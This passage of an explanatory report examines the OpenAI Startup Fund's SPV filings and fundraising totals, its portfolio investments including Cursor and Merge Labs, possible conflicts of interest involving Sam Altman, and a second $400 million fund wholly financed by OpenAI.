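| SPV IV | July 2024 | $29.9 million | $44.9 million | Number unknown |
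| SPV V | December 2024 | $44.3 million | $44.3 million | Number unknown |
| SPV VI | August 2025 | $0 | $0 | None reported |
| **Total** | | **$104.2 million** | **$129.2 million** | |

In December 2024, TechCrunch gave a total of $114.2 million for the first five vehicles. This matches neither total in the table because two vehicles grew after their first notices.

SPV II started with $15 million and now stands at $25 million. SEC's *Form D/A* (2024), an index page, shows that SPV II amended its Form D on 20 November 2024, which a fund can do when the amount it has raised changes. TechCrunch's article, published less than three weeks later, evidently used the higher figure.

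The remaining gap of $15 million comes from SPV IV. Exa's *How Much Did OpenAI Startup Fund Raise?*, a page of search results with a breakdown of TechCrunch's total, lists SPV IV at $29.9 million, while Ithildin's later compilation lists it at $44.9 million. SPV IV probably amended its notice too, after TechCrunch added up the figures. If so, it became the largest of the six, $0.6 million ahead of SPV V.

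News reports also disagree about which SPV received the $5 million that two investors contributed in May 2024. VCPost's *OpenAI Startup Fund Secures Additional $5 Million in Latest Funding Round* (2024) assigns it to SPV II, while Ithildin assigns it to SPV III. SPV III is more likely, because adding $5 million to SPV II's original $15 million would give $20 million, not the $25 million that Ithildin lists, and would leave no money to account for SPV III's own notice.

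SPV VI had raised nothing when it filed its notice in August 2025. A fund must file within 15 days after its first sale but can file earlier, so the notice shows only that Hathaway was preparing to raise money.

### New investments

The fund publishes little about its investments. TechCrunch found in December 2024 that the latest news on the fund's website was a year old and that the site named only a few of its portfolio companies, so outside counts vary widely. F4 Fund's investor profile, *OpenAI Startup Fund Research*, counts 44 investments by November 2025, while All Global News' *OpenAI Startup Empire* reports more than a dozen startups. The higher figure may include repeat investments in the same companies.

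TechCrunch named two notable investments from 2024. One was Unify, which makes software for "warm outbound" sales, or contacting potential customers who have already shown some interest, for example by visiting a company's website. The other was Thrive AI Health, a venture by Altman and the media entrepreneur Arianna Huffington to develop an AI health coach.

Thrive AI Health is the more revealing of the two because Altman helped to launch it. Within months of giving up control of the fund, he was promoting a company it had backed. It is unclear whether he holds shares in the company. If he does, Hathaway's independence from him would matter for this investment. Otherwise, Altman had a say in the project but nothing to gain directly from the fund's money.

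A later investment in Worktrace AI, a workplace productivity startup, had no such connection to Altman. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI Fund* lists the fund and three co-investors in the company's $9.3 million seed round in December 2025. The fund contributed only part of that total.

The fund may also have invested in Infleqtion, a quantum computing company that agreed to go public by merging with a listed shell company, Churchill Capital Corp X. Ithildin found the fund's name in two of the shell company's filings, apparently as an investor in the deal, but did not confirm the amount or which of the fund's entities was involved. The fund mostly backs young startups, so an investment in a company preparing to go public would be unusual.

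### Merge Labs

Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, which develops technology for connecting brains to computers. F4 Fund attributes a January 2026 seed investment in the company to the OpenAI Startup Fund. This is weak evidence, because investor directories often don't distinguish between OpenAI and the fund. The investor could have been the main fund, one of its SPVs or OpenAI itself, but not the second fund, which raised its first money seven months later.

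If the fund invested, Hathaway made the decision, and most of the risk fell on outside investors such as Microsoft. They relied on him to refuse if the price was too high, even though he worked for OpenAI, which was run by the company's co-founder, Altman. If OpenAI invested, Hathaway's control of the fund would have offered no protection, because the money was OpenAI's own and its board was responsible for keeping Altman out of the decision.

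Even if Altman had no financial interest in the fund, as OpenAI said, this kind of conflict remains, because he could still benefit when the fund invests in a company whose shares he owns. The new money helps the company grow, and a high price in the funding round raises the paper value of his shares.

Altman's other investments make such overlaps more likely. Fortune reported in December 2023 that his personal venture firm, Hydrazine, had raised money from the University of Michigan's endowment, the only outside investor in its Hydrazine IV fund. The transfer to Hathaway covered only the OpenAI fund, so Altman could keep investing through Hydrazine.

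### Cursor

The fund's best-known success so far began under Altman. In October 2023 it led an $8 million seed round in Anysphere, which makes Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. TechCrunch reported that by December 2024 venture capital firms were competing to invest in the company. In April 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, struck a $60 billion deal for Cursor.

The price is not enough to work out what the fund earned, because the size of its stake is not public. The fund led the seed round but may not have supplied all of the $8 million. Later rounds would also have reduced its percentage unless it bought more shares. For example, a 10% stake shrinks to about 7.3% after three rounds that each leave new investors with 10% of the company (10% × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 7.29%). The fund could also have sold some shares early or bought more through an SPV.

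The deal's announcement also does not show that the fund has received anything, because investors are normally paid, in cash or in the buyer's shares, when a sale closes. An Everything Startups profile that covers events up to August 2026 still lists Cursor in the fund's portfolio. Directories often keep listing companies after a fund has sold them, so the profile does not show whether the sale had closed by then.

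The seed investment came two months before the first SPV existed, so the main fund must have held those shares. Any profit would go to Microsoft and the other limited partners, after whoever holds the carried interest took a portion. OpenAI would get nothing as an investor, even though its name and technology had helped the fund attract startups.

The deal also put Musk in the odd position of suing both OpenAI and the main fund while his own company was offering to buy one of the fund's holdings.

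### The second fund

In August 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had set up a second fund of $400 million, more than the roughly $304 million that the main fund and all six SPVs had raised together. The new fund made its first sale on 11 August and reported the whole offering as sold in its first Form D, according to VC Beast. The main fund, which at first sought $150 million, had taken more than a year and a half to report its final total.

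A single investor would explain the speed, and The CODEW and Everything Startups both describe OpenAI as the only investor. VC Beast writes that the fund's capital comes from Microsoft and other partners, not OpenAI, but its profile covers both funds and seems to apply an old description of the main fund to the new one.

The second fund was a change of policy for OpenAI, which had earlier said it did not invest corporate money in startups, according to All Global News.

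| | Main fund | Second fund |
|---|---|---|
| Whose money | Microsoft and other outside investors | OpenAI |
| Who controls it | Hathaway, through the general partner | Hathaway runs it, but OpenAI's power over the general partner is not public |
| Who gains | The outside investors and the holders of carried interest | OpenAI and the holders of any carried interest |

Control is the hardest of these points to establish because a Form D lists the people who run a fund but does not have to disclose who owns its general partner. If OpenAI owns the second fund's general partner, it can replace Hathaway as it would any other manager. If Hathaway owns it, OpenAI can remove him only if the fund's agreement gives it that right. A sole investor is in a strong position to demand that right because the fund cannot exist without its money. OpenAI therefore probably has much more power over the second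 fund than over the main one.

If the second fund's investments doubled in value, the profit would be $400 million. With carried interest of 20%, the investment staff would receive $80 million and OpenAI $320 million. If the main fund made the same profit, OpenAI would receive nothing as an investor. OpenAI would also bear the second fund's losses, while outside investors bear the main fund's.

This arrangement largely resolves Helen Toner's concern that OpenAI's help to the fund's startups might not benefit OpenAI's own investors. When OpenAI's engineers help a company in the second fund, most of any resulting gain goes to OpenAI. Altman's personal investments could still create conflicts, but these would put OpenAI's money at risk instead of Microsoft's.

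If OpenAI hires an experienced venture capitalist to lead the second fund, Hathaway could still keep control of the older investments, because the main fund and each SPV have their own general partners.
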